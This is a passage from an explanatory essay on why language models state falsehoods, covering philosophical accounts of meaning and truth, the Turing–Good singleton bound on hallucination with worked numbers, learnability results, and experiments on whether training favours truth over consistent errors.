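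Unlike the octopus, which has read only the conversation of two people, a language model has read what many people wrote about bears and could probably offer sensible advice. Bender and Koller's defenders can answer that this advice would come from the writers, who had dealt with bears. Still, "no way" seems too strong. The theorem by Merrill and colleagues shows that the text of sincere writers contains information about which sentences entail which, and entailment is at least part of meaning. The claim is harder to dismiss for the relation between words and things, on which truth depends.

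Some philosophers think that training text is enough to connect a model's words to things in the world. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) describes a reply by Mollo and Millière along these lines. The string "Elon Musk" appears in the training text because of things a real man did, so a model's representation of the name has a causal connection to him. Also, when developers tune a model for factual accuracy, they select internal states partly by how well the resulting sentences fit the world. *Language Without Propositions* objects that connecting words to things isn't enough, because a model could combine properly connected words into a false sentence. This objection is correct, and it limits what either side can establish by arguing about reference. A model whose words "Sydney" and "Canberra" referred to the right cities could still name Sydney as Australia's capital.

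The paper's explanation is that models have no unit that stands for a whole statement and could be true or false. The paper cites an experiment in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Apparently the model did not store its facts separately. But something spread across the network might still distinguish true statements from false ones.

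Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Bender and Koller. They argue that a speaker's intention determines what a sentence means. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the flying animal and announces that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention fixed its meaning. If models have no such intentions, their sentences are meaningless. An opposing view is that a model's words can get their meanings from the linguistic community, much as people today can talk about Aristotle without having met him.

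If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has not said anything, so it has not said anything false. But a reader who believes the sentence could still book a flight to the wrong city. Hattangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write. One can therefore ask whether a sentence is true as an ordinary reader would understand it, whatever one thinks about the model's intentions.

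Mahowald and colleagues (2024), whom Hu and colleagues cite for the view that models have largely mastered grammar, distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is what people need to use the language in the world, including reasoning, factual knowledge and a grasp of what others intend. Their case relies heavily on evidence from the human brain. Some patients with severe language loss, for example, can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. They found the models of the time much less consistent in functional than in formal competence.

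Under this division, truthfulness is part of functional competence and fluency is part of formal competence. But people learn about the world largely by living in it, so the two abilities could be separate in people without being separate in a system that learns everything from text. The order in which a model acquires them may also vary. In the thread where Abbott changed his mind, Marcus Daniels described using language models to predict simulation output, which consists of large arrays of numbers. In his experience, a model captures the overall picture first and only later learns why signs and decimal points matter.

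### Indifference to truth

According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater conclude that a model's statements are true or false only by accident.

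*Language Without Propositions* mostly accepts the comparison between language models and human bullshitters. But it argues that a model can't disregard the truth as a bullshitter does, because it has no concept of truth, whereas a bullshitter understands what truth is and could tell it if he wanted to.

Even so, "accidentally" is too strong. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but its readings aren't accidents, because they would have been different if the temperature had been. Australia's parliament first sat in Melbourne. If it had stayed there, most writers would now call Melbourne the capital, and a model trained on their text would give the same answer. The model's output therefore depends on the facts, though only indirectly, and the dependence fails where writers are mistaken or silent.

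Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, calls models "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He says a lower rate of hallucination doesn't comfort him, and compares it to hearing that most of an iceberg is under water. By that comparison, the danger lies in errors that readers don't see, and a system good at being plausible could make its remaining errors harder to spot.

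### Many coherent stories

In philosophy, a coherence theory of truth holds that a statement is true if it belongs to a suitably coherent set of statements, whether or not it matches a reality outside the set. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that a coherent set of false propositions could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", though Stubbs was a highly respectable Anglican clergyman. An equally coherent set could include the statement that he lived a blameless life, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either set.

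The coherence theory of truth that Russell attacked may never have had any followers. In *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that Russell invented it while criticising the British idealists. F. H. Bradley, for example, thought that reality is a coherent system and that a judgement could be fully true only by being identical with reality, so his account of truth still depended on the world and not on coherence alone.

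A coherence theorist can block Russell's objection by specifying which set of statements a true statement must cohere with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, some theorists choose what people would believe at the limit of inquiry, and others choose what an omniscient being would believe. Both choices presumably exclude the statement that the bishop was hanged, but they rely on something besides coherence, because inquiry involves observing the world and omniscience presupposes that there is a truth to know.

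Training text gives a language model something like a specified set. The model's output has to fit what people wrote, which is a much stricter requirement than self-consistency and rules out most stories a novelist could invent about a bishop. How well that fit indicates truth depends on how those people came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Most philosophers who now defend coherence treat it as a reason to believe a claim, not as what makes the claim true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Each witness alone deserves little trust, but there are many false stories they could have told, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all told the same one.

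A simple example shows when this works. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010) supposes that a crime has ten equally likely suspects, one of them Smith, so the probability that Smith did it is 0.1. A witness who names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random will name Smith with a probability of 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.5/9, or about 0.056, if he is innocent.

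An accusation is thus nine times as likely if Smith is guilty. By Bayes' theorem, one accusation multiplies the odds of his guilt by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. A second, independent accusation multiplies them by nine again, to 9:1, which is a probability of 0.9. Other kinds of witness give very different results:

| Who accuses Smith | Probability that he did it |
|---|---|
| nobody yet | 0.10 |
| one witness who is right half the time | 0.50 |
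| two such witnesses, independent | 0.90 |
| two, with a one-in-ten chance that one copied the other | 0.79 |
| two, with an even chance that one copied the other | 0.59 |
| two, one of whom certainly copied the other | 0.50 |
| two who name suspects at random | 0.10 |

Even a small chance that the witnesses copied each other removes much of the value of their agreement, because copied accusations would agree whether or not Smith was guilty. Witnesses who accuse people at random leave the odds of his guilt unchanged, however many of them agree, because each accusation is as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty.

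Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proves the general rule for two reports, including reports with different contents, such as that Robert has a gun and that he is a professional criminal. If the reports are independent and neither one alone makes its own content more probable, the two together don't make the whole story more probable. This counts against the philosopher Laurence BonJour's claim that enough agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility where none existed. Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier version of the proof, later decided that it relied on the wrong definitions of independence and of a worthless report. Under his new definitions, which differ from the usual ones in probability theory, agreement can make the story more probable even when neither report does so alone.

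In the proof, reports are independent if, once the facts are fixed, neither has any further influence on the other. Such reports can still be related. Olsson explains that hearing one fairly reliable witness accuse Smith should make us expect the next to accuse him too, simply because it is now more likely that he did it.

A witness can be right half the time and still provide no evidence. Suppose that Smith is a notorious thief, and that whenever somebody else is guilty, a witness who gets it wrong always names Smith. Witnesses will then accuse Smith as often when he is innocent as when he is guilty, so any number of independent accusations leaves the probability of his guilt at 0.1. Lewis's argument works only if mistakes are spread over many possible stories, and here every mistaken witness names Smith. Popular misconceptions cause the same problem. People who are wrong about Australia's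 capital mostly say Sydney, so agreement on Sydney is weaker evidence than agreement on a city that nobody would name by mistake.

Sources in training text may agree because their writers recorded a fact independently or because they copied the same source. Two registrars who separately recorded a birth resemble independent witnesses, but seventy web pages that copied a date from one mistaken source add no evidence that the date is right. Repeated answers from a single model have a similar weakness, since they come from the same training. A model that merely fits the text will follow agreement of every kind. To do better, it would have to pick up on signs of how the writers came to agree.

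### More coherence, less truth

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable and all else is equal. They found pairs of stories in which the less probable one becomes the more probable as the witnesses become more reliable.

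A variation on the ten suspects shows how a reversal can happen. Three witnesses each give a list of suspects and say the culprit is on it. In both groups below, all three lists can be right only if Smith is guilty.

| Group | The three lists | Smith's probability, poor witnesses | Smith's probability, good witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smith and Jones; Smith, Jones and Brown; Smith and Brown | 0.35 | 0.83 |
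| B | Smith and three others, with no other name on two lists | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Poor witnesses are twice as likely to give their list if it is right as if it is wrong, and good witnesses are ten times as likely. Most people would probably call group A more coherent, because its lists overlap more. With poor witnesses, group A makes Smith's guilt more probable than group B does. Seven suspects appear on none of group A's lists, and each of them could be guilty only if all three witnesses were wrong. With good witnesses, group B makes Smith's guilt more probable. If Jones were guilty, only one witness in group A would have to be wrong, whereas if anyone but Smith were guilty, two witnesses in group B would have to be wrong. So whichever group a measure ranks as more coherent, the other group makes Smith's guilt more probable for one of the two kinds of witness.

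Olsson later proved a similar theorem under somewhat different conditions. Coherence is still useful despite both results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures of coherence. A model's answer that contradicts itself must contain at least one false claim. An answer without contradictions gives much less information, because all its claims come from one source, as they did in the answer that put Canberra on the coast.

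## The case that misspellings and false statements are the same kind of error

In OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang doubt that false statements need their own explanation, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume they do. In the paper's theory, a misspelled greeting and a wrong birthday are both failures to tell valid text from invalid text, and they differ in how much the training text helps a model tell them apart from valid text.

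### From writing to judging

The theory starts with a finite set of plausible strings, which can be sentences or whole documents. Each string belongs either to V, the valid strings, or to E, the errors. A misspelling, a story that contradicts itself and a false date can all go into E. The training text contains only valid strings. The error rate, err, is the probability that the base model generates a string from E.

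The four researchers relate this to a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid. Half the test items come from the training distribution, and the right answer for them is "valid". The other half come uniformly at random from E, and the right answer is "error". Nobody has to put the question to the model in words. The model already gives every string a probability, and its verdict counts as "valid" if that probability is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If this procedure misjudges a share err_iiv of the items, then

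err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Suppose a training text consists of statements such as "Ann's birthday is 4 March" and mentions each of 100 people equally often. There are 100 valid strings and 100 × 364 = 36,400 errors. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 20 people. It gives each true statement it has learned a probability of 0.01, and each statement about the other 20 people a probability of 0.01/365. The second figure is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the procedure labels all the statements about those 20 people errors. It therefore mislabels 20 of the 100 true statements and none of the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so err_iiv is 10 per cent. By the bound, the model must generate errors at least 19.7 per cent of the time. The actual rate is 19.9 per cent, because the model writes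 about the 20 people one time in five and gets the date wrong 364 times out of 365.

The bound contains a factor of 2 because valid strings make up only half the test. The term |V|/|E| accounts for valid strings that the model occasionally generates even though it gives them a probability below the threshold. Each such string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, which is only 0.3 percentage points here. For a true-or-false question, with one valid answer and one error, the term would be 1 and the bound would be useless, so the paper proves a separate theorem for multiple choice.

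The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces strings above the threshold and how often real writers do. In the example both do so 80 per cent of the time, so δ is zero. A model that mentioned only the 80 people whose birthdays it had learned would make no errors, but all its output would be above the threshold, so its δ would be 0.2, which cancels the bound.

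Pretraining penalizes a model like that with infinite loss, because the model gives zero probability to statements that writers make a fifth of the time. More generally, if a model produces above-threshold strings too often, scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss. The size of δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling factor. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero, provided the network is flexible enough to do the scaling.

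The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a string separately. If the procedure accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the 1/(2|E|) chance that it appears as a test item. If the procedure rejects valid strings, some of the text people write consists of strings to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must generate such low-probability strings as often as people write them, but the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors must make up the rest. The proof applies to any system that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it uses next-token prediction or a transformer.

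### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

The OpenAI paper illustrates the theory with three kinds of error, one of which is misspelling, as in "Greatings. How kan eye help?" Almost every document contains evidence about how to spell, and the same patterns recur across many words, so a learner can separate good spelling from bad very accurately. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect many misspellings.

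Letter counting also follows a simple rule, but some models are badly suited to it. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials in 2025. Two other chatbots did no better, with answers as high as 7. These models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as the paper assumes, V3's errors came from the model rather than the data.

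The same explanation covers some failures of coherence. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether the correct ending is "her mind" or "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it must get at least half the endings wrong. A mismatched pronoun and a miscounted letter both result from a model that can't represent an easy pattern.

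Birthdays have no pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If the training text leaves a person out, the proof can treat their birthday as if it were chosen at random after training ended. Whatever the model has learned, it then can't do better than chance at judging whether a given date is that person's birthday.

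### Counting the facts that appear once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many birthdays are missing from its training text. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 can estimate this from the text itself. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Twenty million are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 million are about a million better-known people, with 80 statements each. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining text no longer gives that person's birthday. A new statement is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that it gives a birthday missing from the text.

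This is the reasoning behind the paper's best-known result, that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The percentage is a share of statements rather than people, and in the example the people mentioned once make up 95 per cent of everyone in the text. Their share of the statements is used to estimate how often the model will have to write about somebody who does not appear in its training text. The model could memorise the birthdays of everyone mentioned once, so its errors need not be about them.

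The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections. With 99 per cent probability, the error rate for birthdays is at least

sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training statements and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose fact appears once. The term with *N* allows for chance in which facts the text happens to include, and it is large unless there is a great deal of text. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the guarantee is as follows.

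| Training statements | Correction for chance | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 90 percentage points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The paper also shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. Suppose a model memorised every birthday in the text and guessed the rest, treating all dates as equally likely. With 100 million statements, it would almost certainly be wrong at most 20.1 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that users ask about each person's birthday as often as the text mentions it. If they ask more often about obscure people, the model will make more mistakes.

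The link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in training comes from an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considered statements such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A system that predicts text should assign substantial probability to such statements as a group, but almost any particular one it makes up will be false. If half of these statements appeared only once in training, a calibrated model would be wrong in about half of those it generated. Calibration here applies to facts, not tokens. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated for tokens but mostly produced gibberish. The 2025 paper extended the analysis to questions, "I don't know" answers and errors of every kind, and it includes the 2023 result as a special case.

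Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on arithmetic, or on facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. Chatbots were already notorious for inventing article titles, and the pair suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. The 2025 paper gives a similar example, in which three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation and each gave a wrong title and year. The real title has probably appeared online more than once, so this looks more like a failure to retain the title than like the birthday case.

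### Why both sides can use the theory

One argument that coherence and truth are the same problem is that the theorem does not distinguish between them. A contradiction, a wrong pronoun and a wrong date all count as errors, and the same loss discourages all three. Models can learn frequently stated facts as well as they learn spelling. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" notes that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and the same is surely true of Australia's capital.

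Their opponents can point out that avoiding one kind of error implies nothing about avoiding another. A page of perfect spelling is evidence that a model has learned patterns with millions of examples, but not that it will get a date right when that date never appeared in its training data. This answers the argument from fluency fairly directly, at least for obscure facts.

The theory also implies that scale should affect these errors differently. A larger or better-designed network can represent patterns that a smaller one misses, which helps with pronouns and letter counting but not with a birthday that isn't in the text. More text helps with the facts it adds or repeats, but it also introduces people who appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. If that holds for facts, a base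 model trained on ten times as much text could state far more facts correctly but would still invent about the same proportion of its rare facts.

### Testing the assumptions

Assuming error-free training text makes the result more striking, since it shows that a model can learn to write falsehoods from text that contains none. Real text does contain errors, and the authors expect these to raise error rates, but they offer no theorem about copied mistakes, which they describe as "garbage in, garbage out". *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses a different definition of hallucination, which excludes copied errors and miscalculations. By that definition, the invented birthday is a hallucination, but the miscounted letter probably isn't.

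Because the test draws its errors uniformly from E, adding misspellings to E can push the bound far below the model's actual error rate. If we add a billion misspelled versions of the statements to E for the model that had learned 80 of 100 birthdays, the threshold drops to about one in a billion, and the procedure accepts every correctly spelled statement about the 20 unknown people. These include 7,280 false dates, but they are a negligible part of a billion errors, so err_iiv is practically zero. The model still generates errors 19.9 per cent of the time, while the lower bound on that rate is less than a thousandth of one per cent.

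A model with a low err_iiv can therefore still have a high error rate, and the theory explains wrong birthdays better than it explains good spelling. The paper does allow nonsense strings to be left out of the test while still counting them as errors when the model generates them. Doing the same with misspellings restores the useful bound for birthdays. So one theorem covers both kinds of error, but it is informative about false statements only if misspellings don't vastly outnumber them in the test.

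Calibration is the easiest assumption for developers to give up. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so the OpenAI paper calls hallucinations inevitable only for base models. It says they persist after post-training largely because scoring rules reward guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory includes both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but doesn't separate them empirically.

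Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the effect of calibration directly. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A perfectly calibrated model would have made more false statements, but these models became more miscalibrated as the share of facts seen once rose. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which reduced false statements by up to 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy. They also fine-tuned larger models on short biographies, and these too hallucinated more when more facts appeared only once.

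The theory treats unseen facts as pure guesswork, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for scientific claims. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that if every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a model can almost never discover anything. They add a "frontier" of statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them should make one discovery for every error. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. Many facts must be partly predictable in this way from what a model has read, less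 so than spelling but more so than birthdays.

A model could avoid inventing birthdays by rejecting every date it hadn't seen for a person, but *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this takes more memory than one might expect. Suppose a system must accept every true statement on a list and may wrongly accept a fraction ε of the false ones. When true statements are rare among plausible ones, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Limiting errors to 1 per cent of false statements takes 6.6 bits per fact, and with 364 wrong dates for each person, the system would still accept between three and four false birthdays per person on average. Reducing that to one takes 8.5 bits, about as much as storing the date itself.

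Guo and Li prove that when a model has to estimate whether statements are true and its score is the log loss, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact high confidence and some falsehoods exactly the same confidence. Forgetting some facts or becoming less confident about all of them would score worse. They found a tendency toward the optimal strategy in small transformers trained on random strings, and in larger models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real book numbers.

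These errors can occur even if the training text contains every relevant fact, and more memory reduces them. Larger models should therefore make fewer false statements about arbitrary facts, except facts missing from the text. Guo and Li also argue that language and reasoning compete with random facts for the same memory and take precedence because they lower the loss more. If so, a model short of memory will tend to become coherent before it becomes accurate about details.

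*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that calibration alone does not address errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. This is a fair criticism of calibration as a remedy, but a weaker criticism of the theory, because a model with a wrong picture of the world would misjudge many strings in the Is-It-Valid test, and the bound would apply to it as to any other model.

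### Avoiding errors without recognising them

The bound concerns models that try to match all of their training text. A system that only has to avoid errors has an easier task, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the secret language. Belonging to the language can mean being grammatical or being true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, interpret each candidate as a possible world and its strings as the statements true in that world.

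A simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples uses whole numbers in place of strings. Each candidate contains all whole numbers from some starting point upwards, except for one that contains every whole number, including negatives. A learner can always produce a valid new number by adding one to the largest it has seen, so it never has to identify the secret candidate.

Identifying the right language can be impossible. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses that the language starts at 0. The learner has to guess this eventually, since it might be true. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses −1, then reveals −2, and so on forever. In the long run the adversary reveals every whole number, so the right answer is the candidate that contains them all, but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses. E. Mark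 Gold showed in 1967 that identifying a language from examples is impossible in general. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid new strings is possible whenever the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The restriction to countable lists excludes facts like birthdays. If there are infinitely many people and each could have any birthday, there are too many possible worlds for a countable list. With one sentence per fact, a learner then cannot safely state a new fact, because nobody's birthday follows from anyone else's. This result agrees with the theory of facts seen once, although the two start from different assumptions.

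Even where valid generation is possible, it can reduce variety. The learner that always adds one never produces a negative number, even if half the secret language is negative. Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether a learner could eventually produce all the unseen strings of the language and no others. In the example, the learner would have to include −1,000 if the language contains every whole number and leave it out if the language starts at 0, but it can't tell which is true from valid examples alone. They prove that for any list whose languages can't be identified, no system that generates text token by token can achieve both validity and full breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that a learner can handle more lists if it is allowed a limited rate of errors, and still more at higher rates.

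Chatbots can make a similar trade by declining to answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers, the model must also withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones.

Detecting errors can be harder than avoiding them. Karbasi and colleagues consider a detector that sees examples from the secret language and must decide whether another system ever produces anything outside it. Suppose that system produces every whole number, including the negative ones. It makes no errors if the language contains them all, but infinitely many if the language starts at 0. The detector therefore has to answer the same question that the learner trying to identify the language could not. Karbasi and colleagues prove that, in general, a detector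 that sees only correct examples can succeed exactly when identification is possible.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable list when the examples include wrong items labelled as wrong, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same for valid generation with full breadth. In the example, one item labelled "−1 does not belong" rules out every candidate that contains −1, which no number of correct examples could do.

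## Whether the training objective prefers truth to a consistent falsehood

Pretraining text often contains right and wrong answers to the same question, and models trained on it usually give the right one. The right answers may be more common, or training may favour truth even at equal frequency, because true answers follow rules that a model can learn while mistakes are haphazard. Krestnikov tried to separate these explanations by training models from scratch on text in which right and wrong answers were equally frequent.

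### Two answers to every problem

The main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice with step-by-step working, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one version of the text, the incorrect solution contained a random slip. For example, a slip in the last step of simplifying 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* might give 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15.

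In another version, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket by the number outside it, so the answer to the same problem becomes 2*x* + 5. This falsehood is consistent, so anyone who has worked out the rule can predict the wrong answer.

Krestnikov trained models of four sizes on these texts, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Later experiments used a newer architecture and larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

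### Adding up all the wrong answers

The usual test of whether a model favours truth is whether it assigns a higher probability to a right answer than to one wrong answer. A model can pass this test perfectly without favouring truth.

Suppose a solution can go wrong in twelve ways, which is about the average for the random errors here. A model has learned that half of all solutions are right, but it can't predict which error will appear. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The right answer is twelve times as probable as any single wrong one, so it ranks higher in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. With *N* possible errors, each wrong answer gets 0.5/*N*, so the right answer ranks higher whenever *N* is at least 2.

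Krestnikov's remedy is to count every error that the program generating the problems could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_*N*)).

A model that only copies frequencies has a share of exactly 50 per cent, however many errors are possible. So does a model that has memorised the particular error in the text, because it gives half its probability to that error. A share above 50 per cent therefore means that the model gives truth more weight than its frequency justifies.

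The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Parameters | Random errors: right answer beats the one in the text | Random errors: share of the right answer | Consistent false rule: share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

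Shorter answers tend to be more probable, so the last column covers only problems whose right and wrong answers are equally long. When the errors are random, the largest model favours truth by nine percentage points, much less than one would expect from its pairwise score of 87.4 per cent. No model favours truth when the errors follow a consistent false rule.

The low shares in the smaller models don't mean that they prefer errors, because small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in their training text. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong answers, the share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. A shortfall that large could hide a small preference for truth. On a second text, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was already 57.6 per cent at 12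 million parameters and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

These results weaken the argument that models must be sensitive to truth because wrong answers outnumber right ones. Still, scattered errors make it easier for a model to rank the right answer first, which helps readers of the output. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of test problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with a consistent wrong rule.

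### Errors that a model can predict

A model can work out a right answer or a consistent false answer from the problem, but a random error is hard to predict. The nine-point advantage might therefore reflect a preference for predictable answers, which would favour truth only when the errors are irregular.

To test this, Krestnikov varied the method of choosing errors in the training text but used the same list of possible errors for scoring. In the easiest case, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct product. For example, if a number ending in 2 means "add 4", the text gives 12 × 13 as 160 instead of 156. A model can learn this pattern and predict the error on a new problem.

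With random errors, the share of the right answer was between 54 and 57 per cent in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When a single digit determined the error, the share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. When two or three digits determined it, which is harder to learn, the share was about 48 to 49 per cent. When the errors followed a single consistent rule, it was close to 50 per cent.

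The right answer was still more likely than the error that the pattern selected, by about 65 to 35 at 474 million parameters. Both results can hold because the model also assigns probability to the other errors on the list. If the averages are typical of a single problem, the right answer gets about 43% of the probability, the selected error 24% and all the other errors together 33%.

So predictability matters, but the experiment doesn't show that the models came to favour the false system. They may only have become less confident in the right answer, perhaps because they were worse at the arithmetic. This is hard to rule out because the two groups of models trained on different problems.

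Models did favour the truth over one consistent false rule, which added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer's share was 55.6 per cent for the model with 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent for the one with 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps a false rule is harder for a model to keep applying when it conflicts with the correct working around it.

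Krestnikov found similar evidence in another experiment, which added checks that tied the results of consistently wrong solutions to other kinds of problem. The right answer then won 70.9 per cent of comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47.2 per cent. The gain was smaller in larger models, and the experiment used only the flawed pairwise score. If the result is reliable, it would support part of the argument from coherence, because it would mean that a falsehood is easier to reject when other parts of the text depend on it.

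### What Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper made the bolder claim that models favour truth because it compresses better. On this account, a model needs fewer bits to store one correct rule than a complicated set of false ones, so its preference for truth should grow with the complexity of the false system.

The main evidence came from replacing one false rule with several, chosen at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the right answer's pairwise score from 47 to 79 per cent, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The pairwise score rose because the second rule split the probability of being wrong between two answers, so the right answer outscored each of them more often.

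Krestnikov then tested single false rules that required storing between 1 and 64 constants. When the right answer was compared with only the error in the text, its share rose with the number of constants, from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent at 86 million parameters. Its share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent when it was compared with every error the rule could produce. He withdrew his claims that the preference for truth grows with the false rule's complexity, that consistent errors beat the truth, and that models of every size favour truth over random errors. Compression remains his motivation for the experiments, but they don't show that it causes the models' preferences.

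Nearly all the evidence for the surviving results comes from formal mathematics, where a program can list the possible errors. The largest models trained on fewer than half as many texts as their training set contained. A 413-million-parameter model with the older architecture had a share of only 51.2 per cent against random errors, so the advantage may depend partly on architecture. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, consistently replacing France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo in half of them, and found no preference for the true versions. He makes no claims about commercial models.

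### When the falsehood is more common

Equal frequency is a useful condition for an experiment, but popular misconceptions are often more common than corrections. When Krestnikov made the consistent falsehood more frequent, his smallest models quickly came to favour it:

| Share of training text with the false rule | Comparisons won by the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
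| 80% | 90.4% |

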